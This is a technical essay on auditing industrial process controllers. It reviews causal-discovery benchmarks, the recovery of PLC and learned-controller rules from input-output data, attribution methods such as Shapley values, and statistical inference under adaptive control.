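Ziletti's control loop does not test whether the methods can find the link that feedback hides best, which is the actuator's effect on the controlled variable. Suppose the controlled variable is a vessel temperature and the target is product quality. The methods have to find the effect of temperature on quality, and the temperature keeps varying because the recipe keeps changing its setpoint. They never have to find the effect of the coolant valve on the temperature, because Ziletti never includes the actuator among the candidates. When control is on, Ziletti also removes the disturbance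 that the controller counteracts, since the loop may cancel its effect in the data.

A researcher could score the missing link with the existing code, which records the actuator and exports the full causal graph. This would still be an easier test than the tank under tight control, because the simulated actuator follows its own profile in addition to the controller's corrections, and that profile works like a test signal.

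In other configurations, an operator reacts to the target by moving one of its causes. With no other difficulties, PCMCI+ ranked a true cause first on at least eight of the ten plants. But the operator reacts late, and at least half of the weight in that cause's movement comes from its own independent profile, whereas the tank's heater had no independent movement.

### Direct causes and everything else that matters

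An auditor's influence map must include every effect of a writable variable, including those that pass through other equipment. Ziletti counts an ancestor, a variable that affects the target only through other variables, as a mistake. A method would therefore score lower for selecting a setpoint that changes product quality by way of a valve. Just over half of PCMCI+'s selections scored as mistakes were ancestors. If they counted as correct, about five in six of the variables it selected would be correct.

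That makes precision look better and recall look worse. The average plant had more than nine variables with some influence on the target, and PCMCI+ listed about two of them. Ziletti restricted PCMCI+ to links that end at the target, so the benchmark does not measure how well an auditor could find the rest by following chains of arrows.

The simulated plants are also easier to analyze than real ones in one respect. Hidden conditions, such as the outdoor temperature or the purity of a raw material, affect the target only through recorded causes. With accurate sensors and unlimited data, a method could therefore rule out every wrong candidate, which is not guaranteed in any real plant.

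Ziletti compared the simulated data with three public process datasets by counting look-alikes, which are non-causes that carry more information about the target than a typical direct cause does. The public datasets contain more look-alikes than most of the simulated configurations do. This suggests that the averages over all 119 configurations overstate how well the methods would work on real plants, although Ziletti did not run the eight methods on the public data. The benchmark also doesn't establish how well any method could possibly do, so when all eight fail on a plant, nobody can tell whether the data contained enough information to identify the causes.

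### A real plant and its expert graph

Mogensen and colleagues published real measurements of 233 process variables, including temperatures, pressures and flows, from the helium cooling plant of the European Spallation Source. The data cover three periods, each roughly two and a half to three and a half days long. Engineers who had worked extensively with the plant drew the reference graph. Each of its 23 nodes stands for a subsystem, such as a turbine or a compressor, and each arrow is marked as weak or strong.

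The graph links subsystems rather than individual variables, so it is a coarse check. The high-pressure compressor has 22 variables and the oil and gas removal unit has 15, so a single arrow between them would cover 330 possible links. A method could link the wrong pressure to the wrong temperature and still get credit for the arrow.

Mogensen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the graph is correct, and they doubt that a plant this complex has only one correct graph. They left out a shared system that interacts with all six turbines because they expected its influence to be weak in stable operation. If that system made two turbines move together, the scoring would count a link between them as an error, even though the dependence is real. Some of the weak arrows represent effects that appear only under certain conditions, so the scoring could also penalize a method for missing an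 effect that never occurred during the record. Mogensen and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences between methods on this dataset.

Any expert graph also poses a problem for an audit, because the engineers who draw it rely on much the same knowledge that went into the piping diagrams the auditor wants to check. A high score against the graph shows that a method agrees with what people at the plant already believe. If the method found an undocumented link, perhaps the most valuable thing an auditor could find, it would count as an error.

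The dataset also has no columns for the inputs that operators set. These inputs changed only between periods, which could serve as a natural experiment, but Mogensen and colleagues did not publish the values. Even with the values, an auditor could separate the lasting effects of at most two inputs, because the three periods provide only two independent comparisons.

Mogensen and colleagues ran Granger tests on one hour of data and report that the tests recovered some of the graph's structure, but they give no score. Anyone who wants to compute a score must first deal with the irregular recording times. The companion website, *Causal discovery with ESS data*, has a regularly spaced version of the data, made by averaging over short intervals, with the caution that averaging may cause problems for causal discovery.

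### Eight links out of 28

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, a separation stage and a recycle stream, and researchers have used it as a test case since 1993. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares eight neural methods on a version with 31 variables and 1,499 samples. Most of these methods extend Granger's idea by training a network to predict each variable from the past of all the variables, then checking which inputs its predictions depend on.

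Liu and colleagues' new method did best, with a precision of 35% and a recall of 29%. They also tested it on a processed-food production line and on a debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane from other hydrocarbons. The counts below follow from their published precision, recall and error totals. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The guessing column assumes that no variable counts as its own cause.

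| Process | Variables | Links in reference graph | Found | False | Precision | Precision of guessing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman (simulated) | 31 | 28 | 8 | 15 | 35% | 3% | 0.31 |
| Food line | 17 | 83 | 59 | 89 | 40% | 31% | 0.51 |
| Debutanizer | 8 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 85% | 36% | 0.85 |

On Tennessee Eastman, the best method found 8 of the 28 real links, missed 20 and reported 15 false ones. It therefore made 35 errors, while a method that reported no links would have made only 28. Links are rare in this plant, however, and the method's precision was about twelve times that of guessing. An engineer might find its list of 23 suggested links useful, but an auditor could not conclude from it that the other pairs are unconnected, because 20 real links are among them.

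The method beat guessing by far less on the food line than on the debutanizer, although its F1 score was higher on the food line. The food line's reference graph connects nearly a third of all possible pairs, so random guesses are often right, and the method's precision was only about 1.3 times that of a random list. This is discouraging, since the food line supplied real data. The debutanizer result looks much stronger, but the article cites no source for the reference graph, only for the data. The comparison with seven other methods may also favour the new one, because the others ran with settings that other researchers had published.

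*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (Talupula and Sharma, 2026) reports far higher scores on a 52-variable version of Tennessee Eastman, with 1.00 for PCMCI and 0.96 for the paper's own method. The scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen real link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. The two studies used different sets of variables, so their reference graphs must also differ, and their scores cannot be compared directly.

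AUROC can also be very high when the top of the ranking is useless. In the 31-variable version, 902 of the 930 possible links are absent. A ranking that listed 30 false links first and then all 28 real ones would have an AUROC of 0.97, even though an engineer who checked the first 30 would find no real links.

### A reference graph that changes with the operating mode

Murphy and Benavoli compared PCMCI+ with their own kernel-based method on data from a simulated neutralisation tank, in which control loops regulate the liquid level and the pH, a measure of acidity. They generated 50 datasets of 1,000 points in each of two modes. The pH setpoint changes at constant acid flow in the first mode, and the acid flow varies at a constant setpoint in the second.

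The graph used for scoring does not show a variable as a cause if it stays constant. This is a fair way to score a method, but the correct graph for a record is then not the same as the plant's influence map. An auditor with data only from the second mode could get a correct graph with no arrow from the pH setpoint to the pH, although changing the setpoint would change the pH.

The better of the two methods for a plant probably depends on how slowly its variables change. In Murphy and Benavoli's other simulations with nonlinear effects, their method was consistently better at finding delayed links. PCMCI+ was better at finding links within a single time step when autocorrelation was low, and worse when it was high. Strong autocorrelation is common in process data, particularly in large tanks and vessels.

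### A pulp mill without an answer key

Talupula and Sharma, who work for ProfitOps, also applied their method to a pulp and paper mill with 1,275 variables, or about 1.6 million ordered pairs. The method uses a network that they trained beforehand on simulated systems, so it needs no fitting to the mill's data. The run took six hours on one graphics processor. They had no reference graph for the mill, and operators did not check individual links as part of the study. They fairly describe the result as a test of scale and a source of hypotheses.

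Talupula and Sharma also ran PCMCI on the mill. Its strongest links joined a controller to the measurement in the same instrument, one step apart, and the plant drawings already showed these connections. The strongest links from their new method joined different areas of the mill. They consider this an advantage, because an operator learns nothing new when a method rediscovers known control loops.

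An auditor has reason to see it differently, because the links on the drawings are the only ones in either list with independent support. Even these may reflect the control rule rather than the plant's response. A link between distant areas might be an undocumented effect or a false alarm, and only a physical explanation or a plant test could show which.

Whether anyone will check the reported links depends on how many there are. On recordings from a computer-controlled lathe with 104 variables and 104 real links, Talupula and Sharma's method reported 160 links and a Granger test reported 6,164. Even if the Granger list included every real link, fewer than 2% of its entries would be correct.

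### Which scores an auditor can use

Auditors most need to know whether a method can find the effect of a writable variable on the measurement that the learned controller regulates. Ziletti's benchmark excludes this link, the cooling-plant data contain no writable variables, and Liu and colleagues' scores combine all kinds of links into one number. The neutralisation tank comes closest to testing this, because it has working control loops and a setpoint that changes in one of its modes, but it is one small simulated process.

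An overall score can hide this failure. Suppose the heated tank runs under the tight rule h = −1.8T while the valve moves at random, and a method searches for effects of the two writable variables on the two measurements. With enough data, it would find both of the valve's effects and report no false ones, but it would miss the heater's effect on temperature, which the controller uses to hold the temperature. Its precision would be 100%, its recall 67% and its F1 score 0.8, far above the best Tennessee Eastman result.

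Ziletti's results are more useful for links between measurements, such as the effect of a vessel temperature on product quality. They are a reason for an auditor to distrust graphs from noisy sensors or short records, and to treat a missing arrow as inconclusive. Over all configurations, PCMCI+ found about 1.6 of the 2.6 direct causes in an average plant.

Published comparisons often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which weights them equally. A missed link can do more harm than a false one, so an auditor should look at recall separately, starting with links from writable variables.

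Ziletti suggests that engineers first test a method on simulated plants similar to their own. They can also test it on the real plant. If step tests have confirmed 30 effects of writable variables on measurements, an analyst who hasn't seen the results can run the method on ordinary operating data, and the engineers can then count how many of the 30 it found. Even if it found all 30, its miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. The miss rate for other links could be higher, because engineers tend to test the effects they expect to be large.

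## Can the controller's own decision rule be recovered from its behaviour?

When the tank runs under the tight rule h = −1.8T, an auditor can't determine the heater's effect on the temperature from the record, but can recover the rule itself. Regressing heater power on the temperature at the same moment gives exactly −1.8, because the controller computes its output from that reading alone and without noise, even when draughts disturb the tank.

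Recovery is easiest when the auditor can run a copy of the controller offline, feed it any readings and record its outputs. The next best source is a log of the controller's exact inputs and outputs, though it covers only situations that occurred. The plant historian may not contain those inputs. Suppose it doesn't store readings from the thermometer the controller uses, and the auditor has to use another thermometer whose errors have the same variance as the temperature. If the true coefficient is −1.8, the regression then gives −0.9, and R², the share of the output's variation that the rule explains, falls from 1 to 0.5.

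### Formulas from a water-treatment testbed

Auditors often cannot get the code of a conventional controller either. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) reports that several state-owned operators classify their PLC code as confidential, and that some operators cannot see the core logic because it belongs to the vendor. Its method uses only the PLC's inputs and outputs. It applies symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces the data. A neural network generates formulas from symbols such as plus signs, constants and sensor names. The program compares each formula's output with the PLC's recorded output and trains the network to generate more formulas like the best ones.

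Zhou and colleagues adapted this search to industrial controllers. Their version can work in the frequency domain, where a PID rule becomes a ratio of two short polynomials. It sorts the record into operating modes, assuming that a PLC stays in each mode for a while. It also drops the worst-fitting points as likely outliers and penalises long formulas.

They showed why the penalty matters by testing the search on a smoothing filter with a known equation, y(t) = 0.8x(t) + 0.16x(t−1) + 0.032x(t−2). Without the penalty, the search returned a formula that divides the newest reading by an expression built from the two older ones. This formula scored 0.9966 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. With the penalty, the search found the correct form, which scored 0.9959, so choosing by fit alone would have picked the wrong formula. Both formulas return about 99.2% of a steady reading, but the wrong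 one is about 4% too low after a tenfold jump.

The main test used SWaT, the scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore that Meli also studied. The search used seven days of normal operation and produced 15 rules that held throughout the training data. Most of the plant's actuators are either on or off, so under a typical rule a pump runs whenever a formula of current and earlier sensor readings is at least zero. Zhou and colleagues then used the rules to detect attacks during four further days.

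A rule that always holds in the data may not be the rule the PLC follows. One of the 15 rules links valve MV101 to the flow sensor FIT101, and it caused false alarms when the sensor's readings responded late. The delay and the matching tag numbers suggest that FIT101 measures the flow through the valve. If so, the rule derives the valve's position from its effect on the flow, and the PLC must use some other reading to determine when to open the valve.

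In another case, attackers falsified a differential-pressure reading and valve MV302 began to oscillate, but the recovered formula, which includes that reading, predicted that the valve would stay open. Zhou and colleagues count this as a success because the mismatch raised the alarm. But the attackers had changed only the reading, not the PLC's program, so the PLC was presumably applying its normal logic to an abnormal input. An auditor relying on the formula would have predicted the wrong response. The formula also contains a tank level, yet falsifying that level did not change the prediction, so a sensor's presence in a recovered formula is weak evidence that the sensor matters.

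Zhou and colleagues say that their method does not cover model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, or logic with dozens of conditional branches. It probably also does not cover the chiller controller, which searched through up to 100,000 candidate actions.

### Program text from input and output traces

Much PLC logic consists of timers, counters and interlocks, which are awkward to write as a single formula. Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, had a large language model reconstruct whole programs in Structured Text, a standard PLC language:

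1. Software condensed a trace of 4,000 scans, with every input and output, into a short summary.
2. The model wrote a program from the summary without seeing the original.
3. An interpreter ran this program on the recorded inputs and returned any mismatches. The model could request at most three such checks.
4. Chang and Khan scored the result on traces that the model had never seen.

The study tested 47 programs from public collections and compared the language model with automata learning, a classical method that builds a state machine from the trace. Each score is the share of scans on which every output was right.

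| Inputs | Language model | Automata learning |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded trace | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| New random inputs | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour | 0.83 | 0.34 |

The two methods fit the recording equally well, so the fit could not show which had recovered the program's structure. The rare-behaviour tests also showed that some of the language model's apparent successes were not real. Its version of a pulse generator dropped from a perfect score to 0.13. In an earlier trial, the trace gave only a lower bound on a timer's duration, and the model assumed one second when the original used 1.5.

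Most of the errors were in branches that never ran in the recorded trace. Chang and Khan therefore gave fresh copies of the model one extra trace for each of 31 imperfect programs, with events such as a reset after a fault or a counter driven to its maximum. On further unseen tests of this kind, the average score rose from 0.80 to 0.98. Thirty of the 47 programs also came with a total of 275 written requirements, most of them about safety. The original programs met 273, the first reconstructions 250 and the improved ones 271. This method requires running the original program on chosen inputs, which an auditor with only historian data cannot do.

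Chang and Khan also tried the method on HAI, a testbed that connects real controllers to a simulated plant. The model wrote rules for a pump and a valve from a 24-hour record, and these achieved R² values of 0.995 and 0.997 on 64 hours of unseen data. The pump's rule switches at loads of 346 and 352 megawatts. When Chang and Khan used the rules to detect tampering, all 12 false alarms came while the load was within one megawatt of a switching point. They suspect that the controller uses a filtered or unrecorded signal there. Despite the excellent fit, the auditor would still not know exactly which signal switches the pump.

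An R² of 0.995 allows more error than it seems to. If a pump is fully on half the time and off otherwise, a rule with this score could predict the wrong state for nearly two minutes a day, and those two minutes might all fall in the one situation that worries the auditor.

The evidence for the method also has limits. Chang and Khan used a single family of language models, and the 30 programs with requirements share much of their structure.

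### Ways to examine a learned controller

A neural network is already a formula, but it is far too long to read. If the auditor can run the network, several methods can show how it uses its inputs. To illustrate what each method can miss, we add a protective branch to the tank's controller, which otherwise follows h = −1.8T. The branch cuts the heater to its lowest setting when the level drops more than 13 units below normal. With the valve at rest, the level drops that far on about one step in 40,000, so a week of one-minute records would usually contain no example.

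Input perturbation means changing one reading while holding the others fixed, and recording the output. Sweeping the level finds the branch, provided the sweep goes below −13.

Gradient sensitivity measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in each input, usually averaged over many states. For the tank, it is 1.8 for temperature and zero for level. A tiny change in level has no effect on either side of the threshold, so the average misses the branch even if some of the states are below −13.

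Shapley-value attribution, often called SHAP after a popular software version, divides one output among the inputs. The share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out j, and f(S) is the controller's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The formula adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in f when j is added. If the tank is one degree above its normal temperature and the level is normal, the formula assigns −1.8 to temperature and almost nothing to level.

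The auditor can also fit a simpler substitute, such as a decision tree or a short equation, to the controller's outputs. Fitted to a week of ordinary tank data, the substitute would be h = −1.8T, which would match the data perfectly but lack the protective branch. Bezold and colleagues warn that such substitutes may work well only where the training data are dense.

### The compressor controller

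Bezold and colleagues applied perturbation, gradients and Shapley values to their air-compressor controller. The full version runs one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors. Its inputs are the air pressure, each compressor's current load and a forecast of demand up to 25 seconds ahead.

The perturbation test held the pressure at five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and swept the forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. The system's upper limit is 8 bar, so part of the test covered conditions that the controller should normally prevent. At the lower pressures, the commanded output rose with the forecast, smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three as the controller brought in more machines.

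Bezold and colleagues then averaged gradients over 800 random states and Shapley values over 120. Both methods ranked pressure first in every version of the system but differed on some of the other inputs. With three compressors and three forecast values, the average Shapley value for the load of compressor 1 was 28% of that for pressure, but its average gradient was only 8% of that for pressure. One possible reason is that gradients miss jumps. They also added up the commands to all the compressors before calculating the Shapley values, so an input that shifts work from one compressor to another without changing the total would have a Shapley value of zero.

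Bezold and colleagues work through nine cases that combine low, normal and high pressure with forecasts of no demand, half demand and full demand. At minimum pressure with no forecast demand, the low pressure raised the output by 5.55 and the forecast lowered it by 5.24, in the network's own units. After the smaller contributions from the compressor loads, the total was slightly below average. At the same pressure with a half-demand forecast, it was 4.17 above average. Bezold and colleagues see the response to low forecasts as sensible anticipation. An auditor would also ask what happens if the forecast feed fails and sends zeros while the factory is still drawing air, because these figures suggest that the controller would then respond weakly even at minimum pressure.

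They also analysed a controller after only five rounds of training and found that a compressor's load mattered more than the pressure. They concluded that attribution is informative only once a controller performs reasonably well. In an audit, however, this attribution would be informative because it correctly revealed a bad rule.

Bezold and colleagues say the controller still needs testing in rare and adversarial situations before safety-critical use. They compared its performance with the installed controller's on one representative day and left longer evaluation to later work. They also list uncertain forecasts, wear and equipment failure as open issues, and don't know whether the compressor loads really matter little. Their static tests don't establish how the network's memory affects its decisions.

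### A substitute that uses the wrong sensor

Suppose the tank has a second thermometer that agrees with the controller's own to within about a tenth of a degree. A substitute rule that uses this second thermometer reaches an R² of 0.99. If the controller's thermometer then sticks at one degree above normal, the controller holds the heater at −1.8 and the tank settles 9 degrees too cold. The substitute would predict extra heating, because the second thermometer shows the water getting colder.

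If the log records both readings exactly, a regression gives all the weight to the one the controller uses. Rounding or averaging the readings can prevent this. If the two stored readings have equal errors, the regression gives each a coefficient of about −0.9.

Researchers met the same problem when they trained machines to copy human experts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well but drives badly. The paper also cites driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which networks given the car's past positions predicted held-out data better than networks without them but had about twice as many collisions.

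Fitting a substitute rule is also a form of imitation learning, with the controller as the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies copying earlier actions as the most frequent form of causal confusion. Copying is a particular risk in slow plants, where a controller's next command is usually close to its last. When the tank controller follows a very gentle rule, h = −0.1T, a substitute that multiplies the last heater power by 0.85 explains 72% of the variation in heater power without using the temperature.

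de Haan and colleagues resolved the confusion through interventions, either asking the expert what to do in chosen states or trying out candidate rules. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead set the starting state of the system, which they demonstrated on two small control problems. An auditor with a runnable controller has an expert who answers any number of questions. Raising one thermometer reading by a degree while leaving the other alone shows at once which one the controller uses.

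The controller may have learned to rely on a false cue, especially if engineers trained it on operators' records. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a rule copied from indirect measurements can predict very well in training but become brittle when the measuring channel changes, as it might after a sensor is recalibrated. An accurate substitute for the controller would copy this flaw, so a high fit would not reveal it.

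Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, looked for false cues in a finished driving system by removing one object at a time from its view. They compared the change in the planned path with a physics-based estimate of whether the object could matter, given its position, speed and type. Relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, but in some scenes an irrelevant one shifted the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the usual error scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

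In a plant, engineers could use their knowledge of the equipment in place of the physical estimate, but they would have to apply it carefully. The heater has no effect on the tank's level, so a crude check might flag the level as an irrelevant input to the heater's rule, even though the rule uses it to keep the heater from running dry.

### Readings that never occur together

Shapley values require a model's average output when some inputs are unknown. One common way to fill in the missing values, the interventional version, draws them from the whole record regardless of the known inputs. With two thermometers, it may pair a reading of +3 with one of −3, and a network that never saw such a pair in training could output almost anything. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that this method can produce incorrect explanations and hide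 a model's dependence on an input.

The conditional version draws missing values only from cases that match the known inputs. This avoids strange combinations of inputs but can give credit to an input that the controller doesn't use. If the tank's two thermometers always agree and both show +1, each gets a Shapley value of −0.9, although the controller reads only one. In simulations with a function that didn't use one of its two inputs, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) found that the conditional values were much more sensitive to the correlation between the inputs.

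*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that each version suits a different question. An auditor who wants to know which sensors the controller uses should generally choose the interventional version and check which combinations it tried. A third version draws every missing value separately, which makes impossible combinations even more common. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this third version the clearest, so an explanation that people find clear may rest on especially unrealistic inputs.

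The auditor should deliberately test some combinations of sensor readings that never occur in normal operation, because a faulty sensor can produce them. For example, two thermometers in the same water can show temperatures six degrees apart if one is broken. The auditor should report these results separately, since averaging them with results from random combinations would hide them.

### From ordinary days to emergencies

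If a substitute rule matches the controller on 10,000 independent ordinary steps, we can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than about 3 steps in 10,000, as long as the plant keeps operating in the same way. The tank's protective branch acts on only one step in 40,000, so a substitute without that branch could still pass. Consecutive steps in a real plant are also similar rather than independent, which weakens the evidence. The bound does not apply in an emergency, because the plant is then operating differently.

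A model that agrees with the controller on ordinary data can still help predict the controller's outputs under similar conditions and detect tampering or unannounced changes. To learn how the controller behaves in emergencies, the auditor has to test it under emergency conditions, preferably offline.

Testing every condition is impossible for a controller with 50 measurements, like the one at the chiller plants, because there are more than 10³⁴ combinations even if each measurement takes only five values. Testing every pair of measurements at five values each, with the rest held at normal, takes about 30,600 runs, which is feasible on an ordinary computer for most networks. This would find a branch that depends on one or two extreme readings, if the five values range widely enough, but could miss one that requires three such readings at once.

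An auditor with only the historian can look up past upsets and compare the recovered rule with the outputs the controller wrote at the time. If the tank's level never fell below −13 in that record, the auditor cannot tell from it whether the controller would cut the heater below that level.

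## What goes wrong when the controller keeps changing?

Data from an emergency two years ago can show how today's controller would respond, but only if the control rule hasn't changed since. Almost every calculation so far depends on a similar condition, because a regression on 400 samples treats them all as examples of one relation. The chiller controller retrained its networks every day, so even a week of its data mixed several rules.

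### The fixed-mapping assumption

The fixed-mapping assumption is that the relation an analyst wants to estimate stays the same throughout the data. In an audit it makes two separate claims. For the tank's temperature, the claim about the plant is that a single function f satisfies

T(t+1) = f(T, L, h and v up to time t) + noise

at every step in the record, with noise that always has the same distribution. The claim about the control rule is that a single pair of functions g and m satisfies

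h(t) = g(readings at t, M(t))

M(t+1) = m(readings at t, M(t))

where M is whatever the controller remembers. The temperatures and heater powers can vary as much as they like. Only the functions have to stay the same, and those of the plant and the controller can change independently:

| Case | Plant | Control rule |
|---|---|---|
| The controller updates its weights in use | same | changes at every update |
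| Frozen weights with memory | same | same, if the analyst includes the memory |
| Switching between modes | same, unless the plant switches too | same, if the analyst includes the mode |
| Periodic retraining | same | same within each version |
| Ageing plant, frozen rule | changes | same |

An auditor can easily mistake a controller's memory for learning. Suppose a frozen controller sets heater power by the rule h(t) = −T(t) − 0.8 T(t−1), where T is the temperature's deviation from normal in degrees. When the temperature is one degree above normal, the controller outputs −1.8 if the previous reading was also +1, and −0.2 if the previous reading was −1. A regression on the present temperature alone gives a slope of −1.23 and explains only 72% of the variation in heater power, so an auditor might conclude that the rule keeps changing. Adding the previous temperature to the regression makes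 the fit perfect.

A fixed rule can also seem to change when conditions change. Suppose the controller follows h = −1.8T but can't move the heater by more than 1.8 units either way. If the temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a straight-line fit gives a slope of −1.23. If draughts raise the standard deviation to 1.5, the slope becomes −0.89, because the heater spends more time at its limits.

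### A rule that the controller never used

Now let the rule really change. With the valve at v = 0, the controller follows h = −1.8T for half of the record and h = −T for the other half. The temperature has a variance of 1 under the first rule and 1.19 under the second, so a single regression of heater power on temperature gives a slope of

−(1.8 × 1 + 1 × 1.19) / (1 + 1.19) = −1.37

The controller never followed this rule. At three degrees above normal, it output either −5.4 or −3, while the fitted rule predicts −4.1. The fit still explains 92% of the variation in heater power, so an auditor might mistake it for a good description with a little noise. Plotting the errors against temperature would reveal the problem, because the errors fall on two straight lines that cross at zero.

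Adaptation can ruin the estimate of the controller's rule, but the same record is good for estimating the plant, because the change of rule makes it possible to estimate the tank's two coefficients separately.

This benefit disappears if the controller adapts because the plant has changed, which is usually why a plant has an adaptive controller. Suppose scale builds up on the heating element and halves its effect from 0.5 to 0.25, and the controller compensates perfectly by doubling its response from −1.8 to −3.6. The heater cancels the carried-over temperature deviation in both periods, so the next deviation is only new noise. With 200 steps from each period, the pooled regression gives the heater a coefficient of about 0, plus or minus 0.11. The auditor would confidently report that the heater does nothing, although the true coefficient was never below 0.25. Analysing each period separately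 would not help, because within it the temperature completely determines the heater power. The auditor would need a test signal in both periods.

If the rule stays at −1.8T while the heater weakens, the auditor has a better chance of noticing. Successive temperatures, which were uncorrelated before, now have a correlation of 0.45, and about 36 samples are enough to detect it. But the auditor can't tell the cause from these samples, because a heater at half strength gives the same correlation as a heater at full strength in a tank whose own factor has risen from 0.9 to 1.35.

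### Confidence intervals when the controller learns from the data

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the estimate's error follows a bell curve of known width. Feedback alone doesn't necessarily violate this assumption, because information about the plant accumulates at a predictable rate under one stable control rule, or under two rules with a switch date fixed in advance. Problems start when a controller chooses what to try next based on how its earlier attempts turned out.

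For example, suppose a controller tries a new valve setting, and each trial shows an improvement of 1 or a loss of 1 with equal probability, so the true average effect is zero. After a loss, the controller drops the setting. After an improvement, it tries the setting once more and stops. The average recorded result is −1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and +1 a quarter of the time. Its expected value is therefore −0.25, because the controller repeats the trial only after an improvement.

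Lai and Wei worked out the general conditions in 1982. Write x for the list of quantities on the right-hand side of a regression, such as T and h, and S for the sum over the record of x multiplied by its own transpose. S measures how much information the record holds about each combination of coefficients. Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, restate the two results:

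- Least squares converges to the true coefficients if the smallest eigenvalue of S grows without limit, and grows faster than the logarithm of the largest.
- The errors follow the usual bell curve if, in addition, S settles towards a sequence of matrices that does not depend on chance. Lai and Wei called this stability.

The second condition is much stricter. It requires that rerunning the same year with different random disturbances would give the learner nearly the same amount of information about each coefficient. Khamaru and colleagues simulated a program that chose 1,000 times between two equally good options, usually picking the one with the better average so far. Over 5,000 repetitions, the share of choices that went to one option clustered around two values, depending on which option happened to do better. The distribution of estimation errors was far from a bell curve, so ordinary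 confidence intervals were invalid.

Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2017) warn in *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models* that this distortion can persist even with unlimited data. They add a correction, computed from the residuals, that reduces the bias but increases the variance. The correction needs only rough information about how the learner chose its actions, which suits an auditor who can't see the learning algorithm. They also show non-normal errors in a simple series where each value equals the last one plus noise. A tank level that never drifts back to its usual level behaves like this in open loop, even without a learning controller.

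An auditor can also use intervals that hold for any learner, but these are wider than ordinary ones. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) reports that they are wider by a factor of roughly √(d log T), where d is the number of coefficients and T the number of samples, and that no method can avoid this in the worst case. For the tank's two temperature coefficients and 400 steps, the factor is about 3.5, ignoring constants. A margin of 0.24 on the heater's coefficient would become 0.83, and the auditor could no longer tell whether the heater warms the tank.

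Praharaj and Khamaru avoid the extra width by designing a learner that satisfies the stability condition and still performs nearly as well as possible. But an auditor can rarely choose the learner, and *Adaptive Linear Estimating Equations* (2023) points out that stability may be hard to verify. If the auditor needs only one number, such as the heater's coefficient, a weaker condition may be enough. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) shows that ordinary inference about a single target can remain valid when the full condition fails.

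Most of this work concerns bandit problems, where a program repeatedly chooses among options and its choice doesn't affect the situation it faces next, whereas a controller's actions change the state of the plant. The closest result for control is more encouraging. *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control* (Wang and Janson, 2020) studies a controller that re-estimates a linear plant at every step, applies the rule that would be best if the estimate were correct, and adds random exploration that slowly fades. The paper proves that S becomes predictable, so ordinary confidence regions are correct for long records. Its formulas also matched simulations of one stable and one unstable system well, even early on. The proof requires a plant that never changes and the added exploration, which a vendor may have switched off.

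### Why good control slows learning

Wang and Janson also found that their controller learns some quantities much faster than others. In the tank example, the error in the combination a − 1.8b, which describes the tank and the controller together, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of time. With the exploration level that gives the best control, the error in the heater's own coefficient b shrinks only in proportion to about one over the fourth root of time. Halving the error takes four times as much data for the combination and about 16 times as much for b.

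A controller that learns must keep the plant steady but also move it enough to learn how it responds. These goals conflict because steady operation produces uninformative data. Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control around 1960. Wang and Janson note, citing work from the 1980s, that a controller that simply treats its latest estimates as correct may never find the right ones.

If the tank controller's only objective is the steadiest temperature, its best rule is h = −(a/b)T, which depends on the ratio of the two coefficients, 1.8, but not on their individual values. Its internal estimates could be 0.09 for a and 0.05 for b, a tenth of the true values, and it could still control the tank perfectly for years. An auditor who found those estimates and copied them into an influence map would understate the heater's immediate effect tenfold. If the controller also has to save electricity,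 the best rule depends on both coefficients, and ordinary operation won't reveal them.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, proved a guarantee based on this distinction. If the best control rule moves the plant enough to reveal the unknown parameters, the total performance their algorithm loses to learning grows only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of trials. Otherwise, the guaranteed limit on that loss grows with the square root of the number of trials. For linear plants, they note that knowing the effect of the inputs beforehand is enough for the slower growth. A single good step test on the tank could supply this knowledge. If b is known to be 0.5, closed-loop data under the tight rule give a = 0.9.

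Some controllers explicitly manage the conflict between regulation and excitation. *Stabilizing predictive control with persistence of excitation for constrained linear systems* (2018) splits each command into a regulating part and an exciting part, and treats the exciting part as a bounded disturbance. *Forward-looking persistent excitation in model predictive control* (2020) describes the controller as an arbitrator between the two requirements. If the historian stores the exciting part separately, an auditor can use it as a ready-made test signal.

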